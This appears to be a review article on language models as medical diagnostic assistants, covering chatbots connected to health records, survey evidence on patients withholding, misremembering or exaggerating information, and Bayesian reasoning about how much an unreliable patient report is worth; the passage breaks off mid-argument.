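# Language models as medical diagnostic assistants: safety, assurance and misleading patient input

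## How a diagnosis is made, and where language models now take part

A diagnosis is a judgement about which disease or injury explains a person's problem. Clinicians reach it by talking to the patient, examining the body and ordering tests. In the last few years many people have also begun to describe their symptoms to large language models, computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. They can ask about symptoms, suggest possible causes and advise whether to go to hospital. Often their only information is what the patient types, and patients' accounts contain mistakes.

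### What each source of information adds

The history is what the patient tells the clinician about symptoms, past illness, medicines and circumstances. An examination finding is what a clinician observes or measures on the patient's body, such as a stiff neck or blood pressure. Tests include blood samples, scans and heart tracings. The health record, now usually electronic, stores diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and notes from earlier visits. The clinician uses all this to build a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the problem, and reorders it as information comes in. Triage means deciding how urgently and where a patient should be seen, usually before anyone has made a diagnosis.

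A 61-year-old man with chest pain says that a heavy pressure came on while he was carrying shopping upstairs, that it spread to his left arm and made him sweat, and that he smokes. Causes of chest pain include a heart attack (a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle of blood), a clot in the lungs, a tear in the aorta (the body's main artery), pneumonia, acid reflux, a strained muscle and a panic attack. His history puts a heart attack at the top of the list. A burning feeling after meals would have moved reflux up the list instead, and a sudden ripping pain between the shoulder blades would have suggested an aortic tear. The clinician has only his account so far, but it is enough to make the triage decision that he needs an ambulance.

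A physical examination often adds little evidence for a heart attack, because many people who are having one show nothing unusual. It is more useful for finding other causes of the symptoms. Much lower blood pressure in one arm than in the other suggests a torn aorta, and a swollen calf suggests a clot that formed in the leg and travelled to the lungs. Telling a torn aorta from a heart attack can decide whether the patient lives, since the drugs that break up a clot in a heart artery can kill someone whose aorta is tearing. Many less serious complaints depend on examination even more. In *Thinking about AI to diagnose symptoms?*, a patient guide from the US hospital group Mayo Clinic, the physician Paul Takahashi explains that he could say little about a hip pain from an email or a conversation. He would need to examine the hip to tell arthritis from bursitis (inflammation of a fluid-filled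 cushion beside the joint) or a fracture.

The clinician then orders tests. An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, can show a heart attack within minutes, though a first recording is sometimes normal. A blood test measures troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. Troponin takes hours to rise, so a normal result soon after the pain starts is much weaker evidence against a heart attack than a normal result six hours later. To interpret the blood test, the clinician has to know when the pain began, and only the patient can tell them.

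His health record adds facts that he might not think to mention. It shows that a cardiologist put a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, into his heart two years ago, and it lists his prescriptions. It may hold an old electrocardiogram, which lets the clinician tell a new abnormality from one he has had for years.

A person consulting a chatbot is usually at the start of the diagnostic process. According to Mayo Clinic, AI tools tend to do worse at this stage because several causes are still possible and the tool may settle on one too soon.

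### How an account goes wrong

Misleading input is anything in the patient's account that gives a false impression, whether or not the patient means to deceive. There are five main kinds, and the man with chest pain could give all of them.

| Kind | What he says | What is true | What may follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misremembered | The pain began at nine | It began at noon, an hour before he reached hospital | A normal early troponin looks more reassuring than it is |
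| Misunderstood | He has no heart disease | He has a stent, and believes that it cured him | A heart attack slips down the list |
| Left out | He names his cholesterol and blood-pressure tablets | He also takes sildenafil (Viagra) and is embarrassed about it | Nitroglycerin, a common treatment for chest pain, could make his blood pressure collapse |
| Exaggerated | The pain is ten out of ten and never lets up | It is strong, and it comes and goes | The pattern misleads the clinician about the cause |
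| Invented | A doctor did a heart tracing last week and it was normal | Nobody did one, and he wants to go home | The clinician draws comfort from a test that never happened |

The invented tracing, the wrong time and the denied heart disease are all false information, meaning that they add something untrue to the account, although the man believes the last two. The sildenafil is missing information, meaning something true and relevant that he leaves out. A patient can also build a false premise into the question itself, meaning a wrong belief, self-diagnosis or demand. If the man asks a chatbot what he can take for his indigestion, he has already diagnosed himself and is asking only about the remedy.

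Only the last row of the table requires a lie. People forget dates, lose track of what a doctor told them, and have no unit for measuring pain. They also play symptoms down to avoid making a fuss, which distorts the account as badly as exaggeration does. Surveys and comparisons with records show that such errors are common. Some omissions are hardly the patient's fault. Mayo Clinic warns that an AI tool may never ask the follow-up question that matters. The clinician will misread the blood test just as badly after an honest mistake about the time as after a lie. The remedy, however, depends greatly on intent. A direct question ("do you take anything for erections?") will often reveal a medicine that the patient forgot or felt shy about mentioning. It will not help much with a man who sincerely believes that his heart disease is gone, so the clinician needs verification, which means checking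 a reported fact against a source that does not depend on the patient's account.

People may be franker with a machine about embarrassing things. In a February and March poll of 1,343 adults by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 36% of those who had used AI for health in the past year said the comfort of looking things up privately was a major reason (KFF, 2026). But some people are reluctant to share. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, in which 26% of those who used chatbots for health said they would be not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, sharing personal health information with one. Both polls asked how people felt and did not check whether what they typed was true.

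### The chatbot used alone

Language models now take part in diagnosis in four main ways, which differ most in who can check the patient's account before anyone acts on it. When someone describes symptoms to a consumer chatbot at home, no clinician is there to check it. The user can reread a medicine packet or take their temperature, but the only other source is their health record, if the chatbot can read it.

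In 2026 the large AI companies began to connect their assistants to patients' health records. In January Anthropic, the maker of Claude, let paying US subscribers link their health records and laboratory results. One of the links runs through a service called HealthEx, which lets Claude retrieve data including medicines, laboratory results, vital signs, allergies, immunisations and diagnosed conditions (Anthropic, *HealthEx*). In March Microsoft introduced Copilot Health, initially with a waiting list, which uses the same service to reach records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing Copilot Health*). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the broadest release in July, allowing US adults on free and paid plans to connect records from US hospital systems and data from Apple's health app.

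Amazon first offered its assistant, Health AI, to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, and later opened it to US consumers through its website and app. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* reports that the assistant reads diagnoses and medicines through state health information exchanges, the networks providers use to share records. Apple has been more cautious. Its November app, built with the medical search company OpenEvidence, is part of a research study with room for 200,000 US participants. Ubergizmo's *New Apple Health App Uses AI To Answer Medical Questions* (2026) reports that participants can choose to share lab results, resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

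A connected record would correct only some of the errors in the table. It would show the stent, and it would show the sildenafil if a doctor at a connected clinic had prescribed it, but probably not if the man had bought it online. It could not show when today's pain began or the findings of an examination that nobody has done yet. If last week's tracing were missing from the record, that would prove little, since another clinic might have done it. OpenAI warns users that a medicine may stay on the list after they stop taking it, and lets them remove entries that no longer apply and add missing ones. This is sensible, but a record that the patient has edited is partly the patient's own account again.

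Many people use chatbots in this way. Kikuchi and colleagues report that in Pew's June survey, 34% of US adults said they ever use one for at least one of eight health reasons; 25% use one to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a form of triage. Half of adults who use chatbots use them to explain symptoms, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In a KFF poll from earlier in the year, 16% had asked AI for help deciding whether to seek care, close to Pew's 15%. Use is also growing. In May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults turned to AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years before.

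The companies' own counts are larger. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week, and Gross and colleagues report that Microsoft's consumer products receive over 50 million health questions a day. Those totals include requests to explain a laboratory result or improve an exercise routine, so they don't show how many people want a diagnosis.

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health do not see a clinician afterwards. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other health care provider. Younger people were less likely to do so. Of all adults under 30, 36% had asked about their physical health and 21% had asked and not followed up, which is more than half of those who asked. Some had no need to see anyone, but 38% of AI health users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an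 appointment as a major reason for using it. In those cases, nobody was likely to examine them or correct the account they gave the chatbot. Only 41% of users had ever uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

### Chatbots with a clinician nearby

A chatbot can also take the history before a visit, so that the clinician starts with a summary. Amazon's assistant for One Medical members does something close to this. It suggests a level of care based on a member's symptoms and can book an urgent visit or one with the member's usual doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon One Medical releases agentic health AI assistant for members*. Researchers in Boston have tried a fuller version with clinic patients while a clinician watched each conversation. At the visit, the clinician can question the patient again, examine him and order tests, but these checks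 come too late if the man with chest pain calls it indigestion and books a slot for next Tuesday. Amazon says that safeguards connect members with clinicians when they need medical expertise, but an assistant can recognise that need only from the member's messages and old records.

The third form is an assistant that works beside the clinician. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Bets on Health Care AI With Tools for Patients, Doctors* (2026) describes one that Amazon sells to medical practices, which drafts notes from live conversations between doctors and patients and summarises existing records. Checking is strongest in this form, because the patient is in the room with someone who can take his blood pressure in both arms. But Anthropic also offers Claude to care teams for sorting patients' messages by urgency, and if the software ranks a worrying message low because of how the patient worded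 it, the message will wait until a human gets to it. And if the man wrongly says that he has no heart disease and the software writes this into the visit note, his mistake becomes part of the health record, where the next clinician or chatbot may take it for independent confirmation.

In a Pew Research Center survey, 46% of US adults were not sure whether a clinician had ever used AI in their care. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). So a majority dislikes AI use in which a professional can check the patient's account, while a quarter of adults ask chatbots about their symptoms without that check. These may be largely different people, since adults who worry about AI use chatbots for health much less than enthusiasts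 do.

In the last form, a service makes the decision itself, for instance by renewing a prescription, and no clinician reviews the individual case. Any checks must be built into the software, such as a comparison with the pharmacy record or a rule that sends certain answers to a human. If the patient's account passes those checks, the service acts on it.

### Safety and assurance

Safety concerns what happens to people. A chatbot that tells the man to take an antacid and go to bed may kill him, while one that sends everyone with a sore muscle to hospital causes needless tests, cost and fear. Assurance means showing, with evidence others can inspect, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A chatbot could be safe even if nobody had shown it, and a company could gather a lot of evidence that has little to do with the danger in question.

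User satisfaction is weak evidence that chatbots are safe for diagnosis. In Pew's survey, 95% of people who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, but a man who does not mention his stent and gets a plausible answer about reflux will probably find it helpful too. Microsoft cites a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, which Gross and colleagues describe as independent verification of how the company builds and governs its AI. The certificate does not measure how often Copilot misses a heart attack. OpenAI uses a more relevant test, in which hundreds of physicians write realistic health scenarios and detailed marking schemes for qualities such as accuracy, awareness of context and advice to seek care when needed. A good score would still be weak evidence that a model handles misleading input well, unless some scenarios include a patient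 whose account is wrong and those results are reported separately.

A chatbot's stated use matters as much as the evidence for it. Microsoft states that Copilot Health "is not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent diseases", and presents it as a way to prepare for appointments. Yet a quarter of US adults use chatbots to find the cause of their symptoms. Evidence that a chatbot helps people prepare for an appointment does not show that it can tell them whether chest pain can safely wait.

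## Surveys and record comparisons: how accurate patients' accounts are

Studies of how doctors reach a diagnosis show that in many clinics most of the useful information comes from the patient's account. It is therefore hard for clinicians to rely on examination and tests instead, even though these accounts contain mistakes.

### How far the history gets a doctor

Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, asked physicians in a general medical clinic to note the general practitioner's diagnosis from the referral letter, then record their own after taking the history and again after examining the patient. Two months later the researchers looked up the diagnosis the clinic had settled on. In 66 of 80 new patients (83%), it matched the diagnosis the physicians had made after reading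 the letter and taking the history. The examination was useful in 7 patients and laboratory tests in another 7.

Medical teachers often tell students that a careful history gives the diagnosis 80% of the time. The article *a is for aphorism*, from Australia's college of general practitioners, traces the saying to the study by Hampton and colleagues, which supports a narrower claim. The physicians had the referral letter as well as the patient's account, and in 37 of the 80 patients the final diagnosis matched that of the general practitioner, who may already have examined the patient. The study also left out 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, because a physical measurement had already given the diagnosis. Counting those 40 as successes for the examination would cut the history's share from 66 of 80 to 66 of 120, or 55%. The patients had non-urgent complaints, and the researchers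 warned against applying the result elsewhere, since physical signs may matter most in an emergency.

Doctors who repeated the exercise in similar patients got similar figures. In one group of 80 outpatients with new or undiagnosed conditions, the history led to the final diagnosis in 61 (76%). *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, followed 100 patients. Of these, 98 eventually received a definite diagnosis, and the history led to it in 77.

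The share of patients whom doctors can diagnose from the history alone depends heavily on the complaint. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites work by Leuppi and colleagues on 243 patients with chest symptoms. Doctors had the right diagnosis after the history in only 41% of them, and the physical examination did not raise that figure. The article also cites research on 341 people who had fainted. Of those whose faint came from the heart, 95% had a history of heart disease, and the absence of such a history ruled out a heart cause with 97% accuracy. This is very useful to a doctor if the patient answers correctly. A man who believes that a stent cured his heart disease might say he has none, and the doctor could then wrongly rule out a heart cause.

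If a patient's false answer keeps the right disease off the initial list of possible diagnoses, examination and tests may not add it. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* reports that the physical examination and urgent laboratory tests did little to suggest the correct diagnosis and more to eliminate the alternatives.

### What patients keep back

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked two groups of US adults online whether they had ever avoided telling a health care provider any of seven things. Of 2,011 people from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small tasks, 81.1% said they had withheld at least one. Their mean age was 36. Of 2,499 survey panel members aged 50 or over, with a mean age of 61, 61.4% said they had.

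| What they had kept from a clinician | Younger group | Older group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That they disagreed with a recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| That they did not understand instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| An unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Not taking a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Not exercising | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Taking a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
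| Taking someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The last two rows matter most for diagnosis and safe treatment, and they are the least common. The question was whether people had *ever* done this, so the 81% is a lifetime total and a poor guide to the chance that a patient is hiding something at today's visit. The older group admitted to less, which is odd given their many more years of appointments. They may have been more open with their doctors or have forgotten, or the two websites may attract different people. Neither group was a random sample of the population.

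Most of the reasons people gave for withholding information were social. The younger group chose fear of being judged or lectured for 82% of the things they had withheld, and the older group for 64%. They chose embarrassment for 61% and 50%, and not wanting to take up more of the clinician's time for 45% and 36%. For 39% and 33%, they said the information did not seem to matter. Patients are badly placed to judge that, and may innocently leave out a medicine that matters unless somebody asks. Levy and colleagues cite a review of cancer patients who used complementary medicines, in which between 20% and 77% had not told their clinicians. One of the most common reasons was that the clinician had not asked.

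In both groups, women, younger people and those in worse health were more likely to have withheld something. The link with poor health was small, but it means that the patients who most need a correct diagnosis give slightly less complete accounts. A related survey, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, found the same tendency among women and younger people when the withheld information was about a serious danger to the patient.

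None of the seven items in Levy's survey is a symptom, so the survey is good evidence that people hide habits, medicines and disagreements from doctors, but only indirect evidence about whether they hide symptoms such as chest pain. Researchers who build simulated patients have nevertheless used surveys like this one to decide what the simulated patients should conceal.

### Memory, understanding and the record

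Many errors in patients' accounts involve no concealment. Researchers measure these errors by asking people which illnesses they have had and which medicines they take, then comparing the answers with medical files or pharmacy data. Simple percentages of agreement make patients' answers look more accurate than they are. If 10 people in 100 have had a stroke and all 100 say they have not, the answers agree with the files 90% of the time but miss every stroke. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when answers match the files no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

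Patients' accounts tend to agree well with their medical records for illnesses that have a clear name and continuing treatment, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Agreement tends to be worse for conditions that doctors explain in several ways or that come and go, such as heart failure and arthritis. A patient whose doctor spoke of "a bit of fluid" may truthfully say that nobody ever told him he had heart failure. Dates are even harder to report accurately, because people often remember events as more recent than they were.

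A patient's account of their medicines can differ from the record for several reasons. Pharmacy data show what a patient collected, so someone who collects tablets but doesn't take them will appear to be taking them as prescribed. Around one in five of the people Levy and colleagues surveyed had at some time hidden from a clinician that they were not taking a medicine as instructed. If a patient who collects blood pressure tablets but doesn't take them tells a chatbot that he takes nothing for his blood pressure, he is right and the pharmacy record is misleading. Medical files also contain errors.

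The way a clinician asks about symptoms can also change the patient's account. Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms* summarises a 2019 review by Harald Merckelbach of Maastricht University and colleagues. In one experiment it describes, people with mild brain injury reported more symptoms when they worked through a long checklist than when they listed symptoms from memory. It is hard to tell whether the checklist reminded them of real symptoms or suggested new ones. Another experiment is less ambiguous. Students rated how often they had common complaints such as tiredness, and the researchers secretly raised two of each student's answers by two points on a five-point scale. In an interview shortly afterwards, 63% did not notice the changes. A week later, those students rated the altered symptoms higher than the unaltered ones.

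### Over-reporting, and how much of it is deliberate

Over-reporting means describing more symptoms, or worse ones, than a person has. Malingering is deliberate over-reporting for an outside benefit such as money, drugs or time off work. Psychologists look for over-reporting with questionnaires that include rare or impossible symptoms, which people who are really ill seldom claim. For memory and concentration, they use performance validity tests, which are easy enough that most people with real impairments pass, so failing one suggests poor effort.

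The rates vary mostly with where the patients come from and what they stand to gain. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies of 6,484 patients in ordinary care and found that 16% failed a performance validity test. The rate was 10% in the four studies that excluded patients with something to gain. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered assessments requested by insurers, employers and other third parties, where money is usually at stake. It combined 44 studies of 9,794 people and found a pooled exaggeration rate of 35%, with single studies ranging from 17% to 67%. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites rates of malingering from about 5% in clinics to over 50% in legal settings.

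The clinical figures are a better starting point for estimating how often ordinary patients exaggerate than the review by Darzi and colleagues. Nine in ten of the groups in that review had head injuries or chronic pain, and everyone in them had an incentive to exaggerate. The review also concludes that exaggeration may occur in almost half of women and about a third of men. But the first figure comes from studies in which at least 40% of the patients were women, and the second from studies with a smaller share of women, so they are not rates for women and men.

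Estimates of non-credible performance depend on the threshold as well as the setting. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* reports that 15% to 49% of adults seeking a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder gave non-credible results when researchers counted a single failed test, and 9% to 19% when they required several failures. A single failure is weak evidence because honest patients fail too. Roor and colleagues give the example of a test that detects 69% of invalid performances and passes 90% of valid ones. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom perform invalidly, it would correctly flag 69 and wrongly flag 90, so only 43% of the failures would be invalid performances.

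Over-reporting also does not prove an intention to deceive. Dandachi-FitzGerald, Hoes and colleagues (2026), in *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests*, studied 168 patients assessed for psychological problems at a Dutch hospital. On a questionnaire of implausible symptoms, 26% scored above the cutoff. Patients with higher scores tended to have more alexithymia, a lasting difficulty in recognising and describing one's own feelings and bodily sensations. This link held among the 84 patients who said they expected no help with work, housing, benefits or the like (a correlation of 0.35). A patient with alexithymia may sincerely describe ordinary tiredness as a symptom of disease. Only 3.6% scored above the main cutoff on a second scale, of physical complaints rare among hospital patients, so the over-reporting in this hospital was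 mostly of psychological symptoms.

Clinicians are poor at spotting distorted accounts by impression. In an article for the Society of Clinical Psychology, Merckelbach and Brechje Dandachi-FitzGerald describe asking neuropsychologists to predict which patients would give them. The neuropsychologists doubted 51 patients, 35 of whom passed the validity tests, and believed 152, 14 of whom failed. *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes a study in which researchers sent six actors simulating post-traumatic stress disorder to a treatment centre. The clinicians noticed nothing until the researchers told them that there were impostors, and then they identified half of the actors but wrongly suspected 57% of the real patients.

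### Sick notes and controlled drugs

There is less evidence about lying for a particular benefit. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms* cites research in which 34% of people said they had feigned symptoms, often minor ones such as headaches or fevers. Sick leave was the most common motive, at 36%. Like the figures on withholding, these count people who have done it at least once, so they don't measure how many current requests for a sick note are based on an invented illness.

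Darzi and colleagues' review cites a survey in which 131 US neuropsychologists estimated that 30% of people claiming for injury or disability exaggerated, with 41% for mild head injury and 2% for vascular dementia. These were the experts' impressions, and impressions do badly when researchers test them. The review also cites a Norwegian trial with 5,888 participants in which independent assessors recommended less sick leave than the patient's own doctor in 29% of cases, the same amount in 68% and more in 3%. The 29% does not measure undeserved leave, because two doctors can disagree about how long an honest patient should stay off work.

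A prescription database for controlled drugs can show that a patient collected the same painkiller from several doctors, but not whether the pain was real. A patient with badly treated pain may do this, and so may one who sells the tablets. Survey answers about medicines don't show whether the need was real either. For example, the 9% to 14% of respondents in Levy's survey who had hidden taking someone else's prescription may have needed the drug.

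### Whether people tell a machine more than a doctor

Most of the older experiments suggest that people admit more to a machine, at least about embarrassing matters. In a study led by the psychologist Gale Lucas, people talked to a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen. They were more open about their symptoms when they believed that no person was observing, according to USC Today, the University of Southern California's news service. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, a survey experiment, found that people reported more socially undesirable behaviour to automated interviewers than to human ones, and more by text than by voice. For example, they disclosed more about drinking to automated interviewers, and more about smoking and sexual partners by text.

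A later study by Lucas and colleagues, cited in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, found that US service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in the standard post-deployment assessment. Some of the difference may be because answers to the standard assessment go into a service member's health record and may affect later postings.

By contrast, *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (University of Würzburg, 2026) describes an experiment in which Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people to report either an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, telling them that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the report. Reports meant for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency, and they were shorter, averaging 229 characters against 256. The gap also appeared among people who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers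 suspect that people doubt a machine can grasp what is particular about their case, and they think the difference is large enough to lead to wrong advice. However, the roughly 27 missing characters matter only if they would have held a useful fact.

These results may be compatible. In the first group of studies, an interviewer asked direct questions, some about things people are ashamed of, and people felt less shame answering a machine. In the German experiment, people had to decide for themselves what to write about a headache, which is hardly shameful, and they put less effort into describing it to a machine. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* makes a related point, that distrust of algorithms in high-stakes settings such as health care may override people's openness with machines. If this is right, patients would tell a chatbot more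 than a doctor about drinking and sex but less about the details of a pain, unless it asked for them. The Würzburg team recommends that developers program chatbots to request missing details and show users examples of good descriptions.

In the long-term field study *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), people who kept a diary with an AI system said they had shared more with it than they would with other people, including a bereavement, because it did not judge them. These were self-reports, and nobody compared the diaries with what participants told friends or doctors. *LLMs for health* (2026) asked people how likely they would be to share information such as their medical data with a chatbot in an imagined situation, so it measured willingness to share, not actual sharing.

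### What the accounts are measured against

Researchers need another source to check a patient's account against, and all the available sources have faults. Hampton and colleagues checked the diagnosis made from the history against the one the same clinic held two months later. If a patient's misleading story had led the physician to a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in those two months had contradicted it, the study would have counted that patient as a success for the history. Relying on the high figures for history-taking therefore means assuming much of what a study of misleading patients would need to test.

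Studies of exaggeration identify it using rules that combine test scores with clinical signs. Darzi and colleagues found that nobody had shown any of these rules to be reliable or valid, and for this and other reasons they rated their own estimate of 35% as low-certainty evidence. Surveys of withholding rely entirely on what respondents report, and Levy and colleagues expect that people who hide things from doctors also hide some of them from surveys. In the disclosure experiments, researchers often treat the more embarrassing answer as the truer one. This is usually reasonable for drinking, but less so for symptoms, which people also exaggerate.

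A blood or urine test is often a better check on whether a patient has recently taken a particular drug than the patient's account or pharmacy records.

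## Probability theory: what an unreliable report is worth

Researchers have only rough measurements of how often patients misreport, and the rates vary widely with the setting. Probability theory lets a clinician calculate how much a report should change the probability of a diagnosis, given that some similar reports are wrong. It cannot show whether a particular patient is right. The calculation needs only multiplication and division.

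### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose that 5% of the people who come to a clinic with some complaint have a particular disease. (The numbers in this example are made up.) Of 2,000 such people, 100 have the disease and 1,900 do not, so the odds of disease are 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. Odds compare the people who have the disease with those who don't, whereas a probability compares them with everyone, so odds of 1 to 19 are the same as a probability of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

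A certain symptom occurs in 80% of people with the disease and in 10% of people without it. Its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable it is if the disease is present than if it is absent, is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

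Odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. Counting people gives the same result. Of the 2,000 people, 80 with the disease and 190 without it have the symptom, and 80 is about 30% of 270.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the disease unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the patient does not have the symptom, the ratio is 20% divided by 90%, or 0.22, and the probability drops from 5% to 1.2%.

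The starting probability, called the prior, matters as much as the likelihood ratio. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), an introduction to probability for forensic science, gives the example of an imaginary HIV test whose positive result is about 500 times as likely in someone with the virus as in someone without it. If 1 person in 400 has the virus, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only a 56% chance of having it.

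### From a symptom to a report of one

The 30% figure is correct if the clinician knows that the patient has the symptom, but a chatbot has only the patient's claim to have it. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, studied how people should weigh evidence in court, and they distinguish testimony about an event from the event itself. They write that failure to do this "has caused no end of difficulties" in earlier research on witnesses.

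A patient may report a symptom because he has it, or he may report it without having it. Let *s* be the share of people with the disease who have the symptom, *a* the chance that someone who has the symptom reports it, and *b* the chance that someone who does not have it reports it anyway. Then, writing P for probability:

P(report given disease) = a·s + b·(1 − s)

The term a·s covers the true reports and b·(1 − s) covers the false ones. The same formula works for people without the disease, with *s* as the share of them who have the symptom.

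Suppose that patients report nine in ten of the symptoms they have (a = 0.9) and one in ten of the symptoms they don't have (b = 0.1). Then the chance of a report is:

- with the disease, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- without the disease, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The report's likelihood ratio is 0.74 divided by 0.18, or about 4.1, roughly half the symptom's ratio of 8. The report raises the probability of disease from 5% to about 18%, compared with 30% if the symptom were certain. Of the 100 people with the disease, 74 report the symptom. Of the 1,900 people without the disease, 190 have the symptom but 342 report it, and half of those reports are false.

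Invented symptoms make a patient's "yes" weaker evidence, but forgotten ones do not. If patients still forgot one symptom in ten but never invented any, a "yes" would keep its full likelihood ratio of 8, because forgetting removes the same share of reports from patients with and without the disease. If they invented symptoms at the same rate as before but never forgot any, the ratio would fall to 4.3. Only forgetting weakens a "no". With both kinds of error, a "no" lowers the probability of disease from 5% to 1.6%, whereas a true absence would lower it to 1.2%.

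Misreporting also costs strong evidence more than weak evidence. The table uses the same prior and the same error rates for four symptoms.

| How common the symptom is with the disease, and without | Ratio if the clinician is sure of it | Ratio if the patient reports it | Probability of disease if sure | Probability if reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40%, 20% | 2 | 1.6 | 10% | 8% |
| 80%, 10% | 8 | 4.1 | 30% | 18% |
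| 80%, 1% | 80 | 6.9 | 81% | 27% |
| 80%, never | no limit | 7.4 | 100% | 28% |

The symptom in the last row occurs only in this disease, so a clinician who saw it could make the diagnosis from it alone. A patient's report of the symptom gives a probability of only 28%. D'Agostini shows that a report's ratio can never exceed *a* divided by *b*, which is 9 here, however strongly the fact itself would support the diagnosis.

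People are not good at allowing for a source's unreliability by intuition. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 US soldiers reports from sources of known reliability and asked for the odds between two hypotheses. Their odds were usually too cautious. But as the sources became less reliable, the soldiers' odds rose relative to the correct ones, and with the least reliable sources they were generally too confident. They seemed to judge each report as if it were true and then scale the result down by the source's reliability, which does not reduce strong evidence enough. The soldiers were not clinicians, but a doctor who hears a dramatic symptom from a doubtful witness could easily make the same mistake.

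### When the difference changes the treatment

Whether 18% or 30% is the right figure matters only if the clinician would act differently. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, tie the choice to the benefits and harms of treatment. Suppose that treating someone who has the disease brings a benefit, and treating someone who does not have it does some harm. At probability *p*, the expected gain from treating is p × benefit and the expected loss is (1 − p) × harm. The two are equal when

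p = harm / (harm + benefit)

and above that threshold treatment is worth giving. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A clinician who takes the report at face value gets 30% and treats. One who allows for misreporting gets 18% and does not.

Testing first is often better than either treating or withholding treatment. Pauker and Kassirer use two thresholds: below the lower one the clinician withholds treatment, above the upper one the clinician treats without testing, and in between the test result decides. A harmless test that is positive in 95% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it has a likelihood ratio of 19 for a positive result. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it is worth doing at any probability of disease from about 1.3% to 83%. Both 18% and 30% are well inside that range, so the clinician would order the test either way. Real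 tests carry some risk, which narrows the range. Misreporting reverses the decision when no test is available or the result would come too late. Someone asking a chatbot at home is in that position until he goes somewhere that can test him.

In an emergency the threshold is much lower. If leaving a heart attack untreated is 99 times as bad as sending a healthy man to hospital, the threshold for sending him is 1%, so a reported symptom justifies the ambulance whether it puts the probability of a heart attack at 18% or 30%. A false "yes" does little harm in that case, but a false "no", such as the man's belief that he has no heart disease, is dangerous.

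### Why more questions do not cure a coherent false story

Asking more questions is a natural response to a doubtful report, and Bayes' rule seems to support it because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1% and each answer that fits it has a likelihood ratio of 4.1. One such answer raises the probability to 4%, three raise it to 41% and five raise it to 92%.

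But the answers must be independent. Among people with the disease, giving one answer must not make another more likely, and the same must hold among people without it. A coherent false story breaks this condition, because a man who has read about the disease and is convinced he has it, or who wants a particular drug, will give all the expected answers if he gives one.

Let *f* be the share of people without the disease who would tell the whole story anyway. The chance of hearing the story from someone without the disease is then at least *f*, however many questions the clinician asks. The chance of hearing it from someone with the disease is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio of the whole story cannot exceed 1/*f*.

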